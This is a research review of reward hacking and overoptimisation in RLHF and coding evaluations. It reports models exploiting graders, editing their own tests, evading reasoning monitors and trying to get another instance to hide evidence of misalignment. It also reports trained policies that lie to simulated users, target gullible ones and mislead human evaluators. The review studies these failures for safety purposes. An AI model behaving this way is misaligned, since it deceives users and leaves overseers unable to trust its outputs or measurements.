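*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of the four categories, argues that "adversarial" is far broader than the other three. It suggests dividing the category by how someone misspecifies the incentives of an agent that acts on their behalf. The highest reward may be in the wrong place, or it may be in the right place but smaller rewards and penalties lead the agent astray on the way. One agent that was meant to navigate a room learned to leave it at once, because leaving ended the episode without a penalty and staying usually lost points. Another type is corrupted information, in which the agent finds it easier to deceive the person relying on it than to achieve the goal. The critique compares this with executives who inflate earnings statements because their bonuses depend on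 reported earnings.

One of the 2018 paper's two authors replied that they had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others. He added that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, the proxy and gold scores alone might not reveal an adversarial policy, because it could produce the same kinds of error as an ordinary policy for a different reason. To find it, an experimenter would have to plot the scores and also examine how the policy arrived at its behaviour.

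### Current models and fixed graders

It was reasonable in 2022 to assume that models were too weak for deliberate strategies, but this no longer holds for the strongest models. The clearest evidence comes from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, published in June 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation included more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

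METR summarises such results as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software set-up. In some runs, it obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

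As a result, the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

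METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It also believes the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The evaluation is relevant to the dispute because the model did more than find errors by chance. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". OpenAI had also told METR of incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Hiding evidence from an overseer resembles the corrupted information in the critique of the Goodhart categories, in that it changes what the overseer sees but not the overseer's standards.

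OpenAI's later models appear to go further. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which means it more often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test and reasons about how the test works has much of the knowledge that the Campbell model requires, though this doesn't show that it has a separate goal.

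However, exploitation has not risen steadily with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long tasks and measures reward hacking as the gap between their results on visible and held-out tests. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. The gap tended to be smaller for stronger models, although even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell as capability rose.

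A stronger model can solve more tasks properly, so it has less need to cheat on any fixed set of tasks. *EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that reward hacking has only moved to harder tasks. That would reconcile its results with METR's, whose tasks include long ones near the limit of what models can do, but neither evaluation tests the idea directly.

Training matters as well as ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, cites a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of tool-use tasks, V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* describes this as suggestive evidence about the effect of training in one model family. It does not infer a general effect of scale from the rates of different models, because those models also differ in training, prompting,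 architecture and the tasks they faced.

How hard an exploit is to find also affects how often models cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted the solution to a word game in the computer's file system at six levels of difficulty, from a file within easy reach to an encrypted one hidden among many directories. Each of five models was run 30 times per level, and the rate of cheating fell as the difficulty rose. Two of the models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. This is roughly what the capability explanation predicts, since a policy can use only the flaws it finds. Some of the decline may instead reflect how hard the models were inclined to look.

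### Exploiting a grader and changing it

Someone who holds the fixed-source view can accept all of this. A model that finds out what a hidden test checks has not changed the test, which still gives the same code the same verdict. Reading a planted solution doesn't change the grader either. Models can game these graders, but their skill at it doesn't make the graders respond to the policy.

Cases where a model edits its own tests are harder to classify. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that deleted or modified the file containing the tests. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies depend on their rewards, describes such behaviour emerging when OpenAI's o3-mini was trained on coding tasks with a weak grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests. The policy gradually learned to modify the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly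 80%.

Whether editing the tests counts as manipulating the reward source or as ordinary exploitation depends on what we count as the source. If the source is the set of tests, the policy changed it, because the same code would fail before the edit and pass afterwards. If the source is the whole procedure, which runs whatever tests are present at the end, the policy did not change it. That procedure is a fixed function of the files the policy leaves behind, and the policy found files that the procedure scores too highly.

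The first description fits the fixed-source view well. The policy could access its tests, and the edit earned credit because the score rose within the same attempt. The gold-model testbed offers no such access. But the capability explanation also fits, because o3-mini is far stronger than the policies of 2022. The two settings differ in both the policy's strength and the type of source, so comparing them can't separate the explanations. An experiment would have to vary the two independently.

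The fixed-source side also argues that manipulation doesn't always require a strong policy, since even a learner as weak as the grid agent of Armstrong and colleagues manipulated its source when it had a path. But that agent only had to move a few squares, and the reward followed within the same short episode. A chatbot that shifted a rater's standards would first have to discover which behaviour shifts them, perhaps over many conversations. The falling rate of cheating on better-hidden solutions and the accuracy threshold in the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues both suggest that weaker policies would miss such a path even if it existed.

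Either the weak policies or the frozen proxy alone may therefore have been enough to prevent manipulation of the source in the 2022 experiments. The same is true of the more recent search by Wang and colleagues, which also paired small policies with frozen proxies. Repeating the experiments with stronger policies would show whether a capable model devises deliberate strategies against a frozen proxy, but not whether it would try to change a source that could change.

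## The view that retraining the reward model repairs more than it endangers

Many practitioners retrain reward models during training because policies exploit frozen ones, and they report that retraining raises the true reward. Letting the reward model change may also let the policy manipulate it, but on this view that is only a possibility, whereas freezing the model does known damage.

The first evidence for this view predates the gold-model testbed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF to train policies on simulated robots and Atari games without giving them the true reward. A rater compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. In many runs, the rater was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more true reward.

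They normally collected comparisons throughout training, using clips of the policy's recent behaviour. In one variant, they collected them only at the start. The policy soon behaved in ways the early clips didn't cover, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced policies that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and their rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly.

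A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made a more direct comparison on nine games. They took finished reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was updated as they learned, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

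The frozen reward models had learned from the full set of 6,800 comparisons, so a shortage of labels can't explain the collapse. The new agents found loopholes in these models, and nobody was labelling the new agents' clips. Ibarz and colleagues explain that when labelling continues, the rater marks down an exploit as soon as it becomes common. They saw scores dip temporarily under continued labelling, especially when the labels contained errors, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

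### What several rounds should add

Gao and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction for language models. Their formula for a single round gives the gain in gold score as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance in k equal rounds and retrains the proxy on fresh labels before each one. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then covers d/k and gains

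(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

The sum over k rounds is

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which exceeds the gain from a single round by βd log k.

As an example with invented coefficients, let α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10. One round gains 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.303), or about 5.4. Four rounds of length 2.5 gain about 2.04 each, or 8.2 in total. The difference of 2.8 equals 0.2 × 10 × log 4. Under the same assumptions, k rounds make the gold score peak k times higher and at k times the distance. Here, four rounds move the peak from a distance of about 55 to about 218.

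The extra term contains β but not α. Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that retraining reduces extremal error but not regressional error.

The formula can't hold for every k, because log k grows without limit. In the example, a thousand tiny rounds would gain 19.2 over the same distance. This happens because the single-round formula is unreliable at very short distances. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail below some minimum distance, but they leave finding it to others.

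The assumption of a constant β matters more here. If policies became better at exploiting each successive proxy, β would rise. In the example, four rounds would still do better than one unless β averaged about 0.5 or more across the four. The derivation also measures every gain with the same gold model, so it has no term for a rater whose standards change.

### Four rounds with a fixed gold model

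Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues had analysed but not run. At the start of each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters marked the better one. Each round's new proxy started from the same checkpoint and learned from these labels. The 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a small KL penalty. Most proxies had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million.

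They ran four rounds of each set-up and used eight random seeds for all but one, which had four. They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used to train the new proxy | The latest round's, a sample from all rounds, or all labels so far | All beat a single round; keeping all labels worked best |
| Proxies used to compute the reward | The newest, the mean or minimum of all so far, or one network with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; taking the mean or minimum worked much better with larger ones |
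| Policy at the start of each round | The original policy, the previous round's final policy, or a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies | The original was most reliable; the previous round's final policy did worst |

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences, whichever labels trained the proxy. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. For most methods, the gains faded after three rounds, and every set-up still showed some overoptimisation after four.

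Average scores did not show all of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the mismatch between the two distributions grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

Some of the improvement may have come from having more labels rather than newer ones. By the fourth round, a proxy trained on all the labels had about four times as many as the first. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation even without new rounds, and that their proxies barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. But proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 labels still clearly outperformed the first round, so fresh labels seem to help by themselves.

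The results don't directly test the βd log k prediction, which assumes that distances add up and so requires each round to continue from where the previous one stopped. The set-up closest to this assumption did worst. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that after long training the policy's answers varied too little for it to keep improving. Blending the two earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but didn't repair the runs that had overoptimised badly.

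The formula may still hold in this case. It favours many short rounds, and repeating a round that runs until its gain turns into a loss multiplies the loss. Wolf and colleagues ran at least the first round well past the peak. Their most reliable set-up avoided the problem by keeping the labels and discarding the policy, so each round started with a better proxy and no accumulated distance.

### Updating the reward model at every step

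Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained the reward model much more often in *Cooper*. Their method, also called Cooper, updates the policy and the reward model in the same training step and works on maths problems with known answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model estimates whether a response is correct, given the problem and a reference answer.

At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to a problem and trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model then trains on a pair of responses, one right and one wrong. Math-Verify, a fixed answer-checking program, picks the right one from the policy's responses. An assistant language model rewrites that response to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks the result.

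The program rarely accepts a wrong response, but it rejects many correct ones that are formatted unusually. In a test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses. Hong and colleagues therefore use the program to choose good examples and the more flexible reward model to score the policy.

They checked the true reward by measuring accuracy on five maths benchmarks, and repeated the comparison with two small language models:

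| Reward during training | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The Qwen model's five benchmark scores after training on the frozen reward model average about 29%, so its collapse may have been worse than the reported average suggests. In that run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while accuracy on one benchmark dropped sharply. With updates to the reward model, the training reward stayed near 0.5. The updates didn't damage the reward model, whose accuracy on a separate test stayed near 89.7%.

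Updating the reward model therefore prevented a severe failure in both language models. But it beat the fixed program by only about half a percentage point, and the same program supervised every update. Cooper shows that a changing reward model can work well when something fixed and reliable keeps correcting it, but not that changing reward sources are safe in general.

The experiments also don't show why the updates worked. Ibarz and colleagues thought that loopholes close because the rater labels the policy's exploits as bad. In Cooper, the wrong responses come from the assistant, so the policy's own exploits never get labeled. Training on the rewritten pairs may teach the reward model to attend to the final answer, or the reward model may change too often for the policy to learn to exploit any one weakness.

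### Penalties written during training

A method called Dynalize leaves the reward model frozen and corrects its scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested it on clinical counselling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Every five training steps, a language model checks 32 of the policy's recent responses and their reward scores for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and it can add one new penalty to a list. A second language model checks every response against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response at a step triggers it.

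The policy was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, far larger than those in the other retraining experiments. With the reward model alone, it developed conspicuous habits. About 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Its scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell:

| Training reward | Counselling, best score (out of 6) | Counselling, final score | Writing, best score (out of 100) | Writing, final score |
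|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised both the best and the final scores, although the final scores were still slightly below the best. Neither task has a known true reward, so Baldo and colleagues estimated quality with a language-model judge, the same model that had proposed the penalties. To check for bias, they had two other models judge the counselling conversations, and both also favoured the policy trained with penalties. This makes it less likely that the result reflects one model's bias, but all three could share a bias that human readers don't have.

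They also tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000 training examples. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one. The retrained model was about as accurate on test data as the original (78.6% against 78.5%). A new policy trained on it still showed the familiar rise and fall, and most of the penalties discovered in that run were new.

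Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits after the reward model is repaired, so penalties are needed during training. Their experiment is evidence against repairing the model once, but it is weaker evidence against continual retraining, because they froze the repaired model while the new policy trained. The psychologists whose judgements had trained the original model also didn't provide the new labels. The preferred responses had to score in the original model's top quarter, so the new data could preserve any bias that the penalties had missed. Wolf and colleagues' proxies, by contrast, received new labels directly from the gold model in each round.

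### A moving model and a fixed rater

In all the clearest successes, a fixed source close to the true reward corrects the reward model: the game score in the Atari experiments, the gold model in Wolf and colleagues' rounds, and the answer-checking program in Cooper. The reward model responds to the policy in each case, but the correct labels pull every update towards the same target. These experiments show that updating the reward model can help, but not what happens when the policy can also change the rater.

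In some retraining runs, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program with human contractors, whose standard differed from the true reward. Agents did about as well as before in most games, but their scores were clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, and the resulting reward models trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised dying, which the game score doesn't.

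The contractors labelled throughout these runs, but their labels couldn't correct errors in their own judgement. As far as the experiment shows, nobody had manipulated them. They judged by a different standard, and the reward model learned that standard through retraining. If a policy did change its raters' standards, a retrained reward model would learn the change too, whereas a frozen one would be unaffected.

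Even with a fixed rater, repeated retraining may never settle. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF is an example of performative prediction. It resembles the retraining that Mandal and colleagues studied, but here the reward model is the learner and the policy is the part of the environment that reacts. The known convergence guarantee again requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in rewards can make a very different policy optimal. Successive rounds could then replace one exploit with another, much as Baldo and colleagues saw after their single repair.

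### Steering through the answers offered for labelling

With a fixed rater, the policy still has some influence over what the reward model learns, because the policy generates the pairs of answers that the gold model ranks.

Suppose the true reward gives one point for accuracy and nothing for a confident tone. In every labelled pair, the better answer is both accurate and confident, and the worse answer is neither. All the labels are correct, but they don't show which quality earned the point. A proxy that divides the credit equally will give half a point to a confident falsehood. A single labelled comparison between a plain, accurate answer and a confident, false one would expose the mistake, but that comparison is available only if the policy writes both answers. A policy could therefore preserve an error that benefits it by avoiding confident falsehoods during labelling and producing them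 later.

An ideal Bayesian learner would treat the gold model's standard as an unknown fact about the world and update its beliefs correctly on each label. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this process is uninfluenceable, because each possible gold model determines one reward function. The policy could slow the learning but couldn't steer it. A neural network isn't guaranteed to learn this way. It fills gaps in its data in partly predictable ways, perhaps by giving credit for length or tone, so a policy that could anticipate this could choose answers that shift the result. Retraining can therefore be riggable even when the labels are honest.

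A policy can affect retraining without acting strategically. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress when trained from preferences alone. Agents that explore poorly produce similar clips, and comparing similar clips teaches the reward model little. The policies that lost entropy in Wolf and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect, since comparing two nearly identical answers also provides little information, but the experiment didn't isolate this.

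Deliberate steering would be much harder. The policy would have to predict which of its answers would be labelled and how those labels would change the reward model. Training would also have to reinforce the steering for its later benefit. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the prompts used for labelling came from the same collection as those used for training, so a policy had little basis for telling them apart. Its reward depended only on the current proxy. In the most reliable set-up, before using the new proxy, the experimenters discarded the policy that had written the labelled answers, so that policy couldn't gain from any influence it had.

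How experimenters choose what to label also matters. Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random, so an agent could hide an exploit only by using it less while labelling continued. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This might show the rater unfamiliar behaviour sooner, but on some tasks it worked worse than random choice.

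Dynalize is easier to exploit because its penalties can expire. A policy could avoid a penalised behaviour until the penalty leaves the list, then return to it until the language model detects it again. In the creative-writing run, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45. The repeat was probably accidental, since training gave the policy no credit for waiting. A training method that did give such credit might teach a policy this strategy.

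An experiment with a 410-million-parameter policy is unlikely to show whether this kind of steering is a danger. Wolf and colleagues justified the size partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected the overoptimisation curve. But that finding came from frozen proxies, which no policy could have steered. Gao and colleagues also considered the smaller of their own policies too weak for adversarial strategies, and it had about three times as many parameters as Wolf and colleagues' policy.

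Even if steering occurred, the gold and proxy scores would not distinguish it from ordinary errors, which are common in small proxies trained on a few thousand labels. A better test would train one proxy on the policy's own answers and another on an unrelated policy's answers, with the same gold model labelling both sets. The first proxy should normally be more accurate on the original policy's later answers. If it were consistently less accurate, that would suggest the policy's choice of answers had preserved the proxy errors it exploits.

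## What happened when policies were trained on raters who can be influenced

The rater in the retraining experiments never talked to the policy, but a user who rates a chatbot has just talked to it. That user may believe what the chatbot said and may already have acted on its advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained policies on ratings from simulated users who could be influenced in these ways.

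### Training on simulated users

Their method builds on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up. Many other training methods need a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. KTO makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely, while discouraging large changes from a reference version of the policy.

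Williams and colleagues ran KTO in rounds, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from 2024. In each round, the latest policy talked to simulated users in new situations, and a separate language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective. The experimenters averaged the ratings over each conversation, labelled the replies in the top sixteenth of conversations good and those in the bottom sixteenth bad, and trained the policy on these labels. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

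They built four environments with 28 sub-environments, which cover topics such as gambling or hotel reservations, and generated about 128,000 opening situations.

| Environment | Sub-environments | Policy replies per conversation | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 1 | Supporting a user's harmful wish, such as to drink, gamble or steal | To encourage the wish and omit the consequences |
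| Booking-assistance | 4 | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | 8 | 2 | Leading an undecided user to take a harmful action, which the user then enjoyed | To play down the risks so that more users took the action |
| Political-questions | 4 | 1 | Agreeing with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

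Before training, the policy was almost entirely harmless, apart from some cases in action-advice. Within a few rounds of training, it learned the harmful replies that scored best, and these became more extreme as training continued. It might never have found them, because KTO explores only through random variation in the policy's replies. The same behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

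These results show that even a small policy can learn to deceive a rater when the deceptive reply is close to something it already writes and earns a higher rating almost immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that these produced little more harm than conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

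### Two per cent of users

Williams and colleagues first made every simulated user "gameable", meaning that the user gave exploitable feedback. The assumption that all users are gameable is least plausible in therapy-talk, because many people would value honest advice about a habit they want to break. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with users who gave harmful encouragement low ratings. The policy received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

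When only 2% of users were gameable, the policy still learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. How the experimenters chose training examples may help explain this. If they ranked all conversations together and those with gameable users came top, that 2% of conversations would make up nearly a third of the top sixteenth, which served as the good examples.

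The policy didn't need to read that a user was gullible. In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues changed the clues in several ways:

- When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the policy learned to target users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the "gullible" label.
- When the opening messages contained only faint clues, the policy struggled to tell users apart in one reply but managed it easily in two.
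- When the opening situations were identical, it had to work out the difference during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

Targeting of this kind requires the policy to learn which users have which weakness, but it doesn't require any user's standards to change.

To see how a policy justified its behaviour, the experimenters took one trained with 10% gameable users and had it write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. It almost always described harmful advice as good for the user, and in rare cases it wrote of exploiting the user's vulnerability. In one test, they designed a situation that left no way to justify recommending a drug. Only one of 20 replies advised against the drug, and this was the only time they saw written reasoning lead the policy away from harmful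 advice.

Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its reply, so the examples don't establish that the policy had a manipulative goal of its own.

### Attempts to prevent the behaviour

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety-training data into every round. In therapy-talk, this reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it made the policies look safer on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Even without the safety data, scores on these tests often did not change after training. When only 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, the trained policy scored the same as the original.

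The second remedy used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions. In two, GPT-4o-mini gave a yes-or-no judgement, following a general instruction in one and a written list of principles in the other. In the third, it rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In the fourth, the researchers kept the rejected conversations as examples of bad behaviour. Vetoes often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't always improve results further.

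In booking-assistance, the veto stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still failed to flag much of this behaviour. The failure message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made discouragement easier to learn.

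In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that passed. This suggests that a filter can fail even when it classifies most conversations correctly, because training may extend a tendency that was barely visible in the examples.

### Gameable and responsive sources

All the simulated users were frozen language models, so only the policy changed between training rounds. A user who became more lenient in one conversation did not return in the next, so the policy couldn't lower a population's standards over time.

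In therapy-talk and political-questions, the policy wrote one reply and received one rating, and then the conversation ended. The reply may have been flattering or manipulative, but there was no later rating for it to affect. The same reply to the same user would have received the same average rating in the first round and the last. These two environments therefore had reward sources that were gameable but not policy-responsive, like the frozen proxies of Gao and colleagues. The same is true of the experiment with 2% gameable users, which took place in therapy-talk.

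In action-advice, by contrast, a model estimated after the policy's first reply how likely the user was to take the harmful action, and the program used that estimate to decide at random whether the user took it. If the user did, the program added that fact to the conversation. The simulated user then had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. What the policy said in its first reply could therefore raise the rating of its second. Training also rewarded the first reply for this, because the conversation's average rating determined the label on both replies.

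This source responds to the policy, but the response lasts only until the conversation ends. The simulated user's state changes, while the underlying language model and its instructions stay fixed. One could therefore treat the language model as the source and call the arrangement a fixed function of the conversation, as one could with a grader that runs whatever tests a policy leaves behind.

The trained policy made users take the harmful action much more often, and taking it raised their later ratings. However, the first reply also received its own rating, and users may have liked the encouragement. The increase shows that the policy learned to put users in a more generous state, but not how much of that learning came from the later rating. Training the first reply only on its own rating would help separate the two effects.

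The booking-assistance experiment is a less clear case. It had two replies, and a user who believed the booking had gone through might have rated the second one more kindly. But the lie about the booking also earned a high rating immediately, because the user couldn't see that the tool call had failed. The experiment mainly shows a policy exploiting a rater's ignorance, which doesn't require changing the rater's standards.

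Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to users, such as changes to their preferences. They add that some of their examples also fit a mathematical description in which the policy modifies the user's reward function.

### What the experimenters could check exactly

The booking tool always returned an error, so any claim of a successful booking was false. GPT-4o-mini only had to judge whether a reply made such a claim. In action-advice, the program recorded whether each simulated user took the harmful action, which gave an exact count within the simulation.

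GPT-4o-mini was the only judge for the other measures of harm. In the milder therapy-talk topics, such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this information, the measured harm rate could not exceed about 85%.

They also had no separate score for how well users fared. They use "ground truth reward" to mean the user ratings themselves, which they assume a developer could monitor in a deployed product. Training maximised these ratings, so in a testbed with a known true reward, the ratings would be the proxy.

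### Human evaluators and known answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators and tasks with known answers. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Earlier readers had established the correct answer without a time limit. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

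The question-answering policy had 7 billion parameters and was trained against one of two reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. A second policy of the same size was trained to write programs. It was rewarded when a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

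The human evaluation came after training. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each question-answering output, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The outputs covered 250 questions per task and came from the model before and after training. Evaluators did not know which version had produced an output, earned more for correct judgements, and never saw the same question twice.

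| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before to after | Wrong outputs accepted, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

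Training barely improved the policies' correctness, but evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often. When they judged the policy trained with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Wen and colleagues measured the acceptance of wrong outputs only on questions that the policy answered incorrectly both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase.

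The trained question-answering policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When the experimenters trained policies on correctness instead, the outputs were correct more often, and wrong ones misled people far less often.

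These results show that outputs exploiting flaws in an automatic proxy can also mislead people. They don't show that the policy changed anyone's standards. No evaluator took part in training, and the evaluators judged both versions' outputs without knowing the source, so a general decline in their judgement would have affected both. Training made the outputs harder to judge without changing the evaluators or the reward.

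### Raters who believe what the policy tells them

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined persuadable simulated raters with an exact measure of how well the rater did. In its main environment, a chatbot advises a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot sees a table of each product's features, some of which may be unspecified, but the shopper has to ask about them. A frozen model with 70 billion parameters plays the shopper, makes the purchase and compares the service it received in two conversations. These comparisons train the reward model.

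The true reward comes from the table. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that lacks the feature they need scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scores 0.8.

When shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true reward fell below zero. The trained chatbot would claim that one of three televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted when none did. Liang and colleagues explain that a rating given this early depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can raise it by making the shopper too optimistic.

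To fix this, they simulated the outcome and showed it to the shopper before asking for a rating. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false claim no longer made the purchase look better. With this change, satisfaction and the true reward rose together, and the true reward ended above zero.

The chatbot changed the shoppers' beliefs but not their requirement, and the rating model treated the same conversation the same way throughout. This is another gameable source. It would also have been policy-responsive if the shopper had returned to the same chatbot, trusted it more, and rated its next answer higher.

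### When the policy is also the judge

A language model that trains on its own judgements might seem a clearer case of a changing reward source. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without seeing the solutions, and train to prefer the answers it accepted. A hidden check compared the final answers with the known solutions. Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate for a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

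In such a loop, the acceptance rate can rise because the policy's answers become more convincing or because training the policy also makes the judge more lenient. To separate these causes, Zhou showed the policy's answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers had become more convincing to an unchanged judge. The comparison doesn't measure how much the updated judge changed, but it shows that a gameable source was enough to produce much of the effect.

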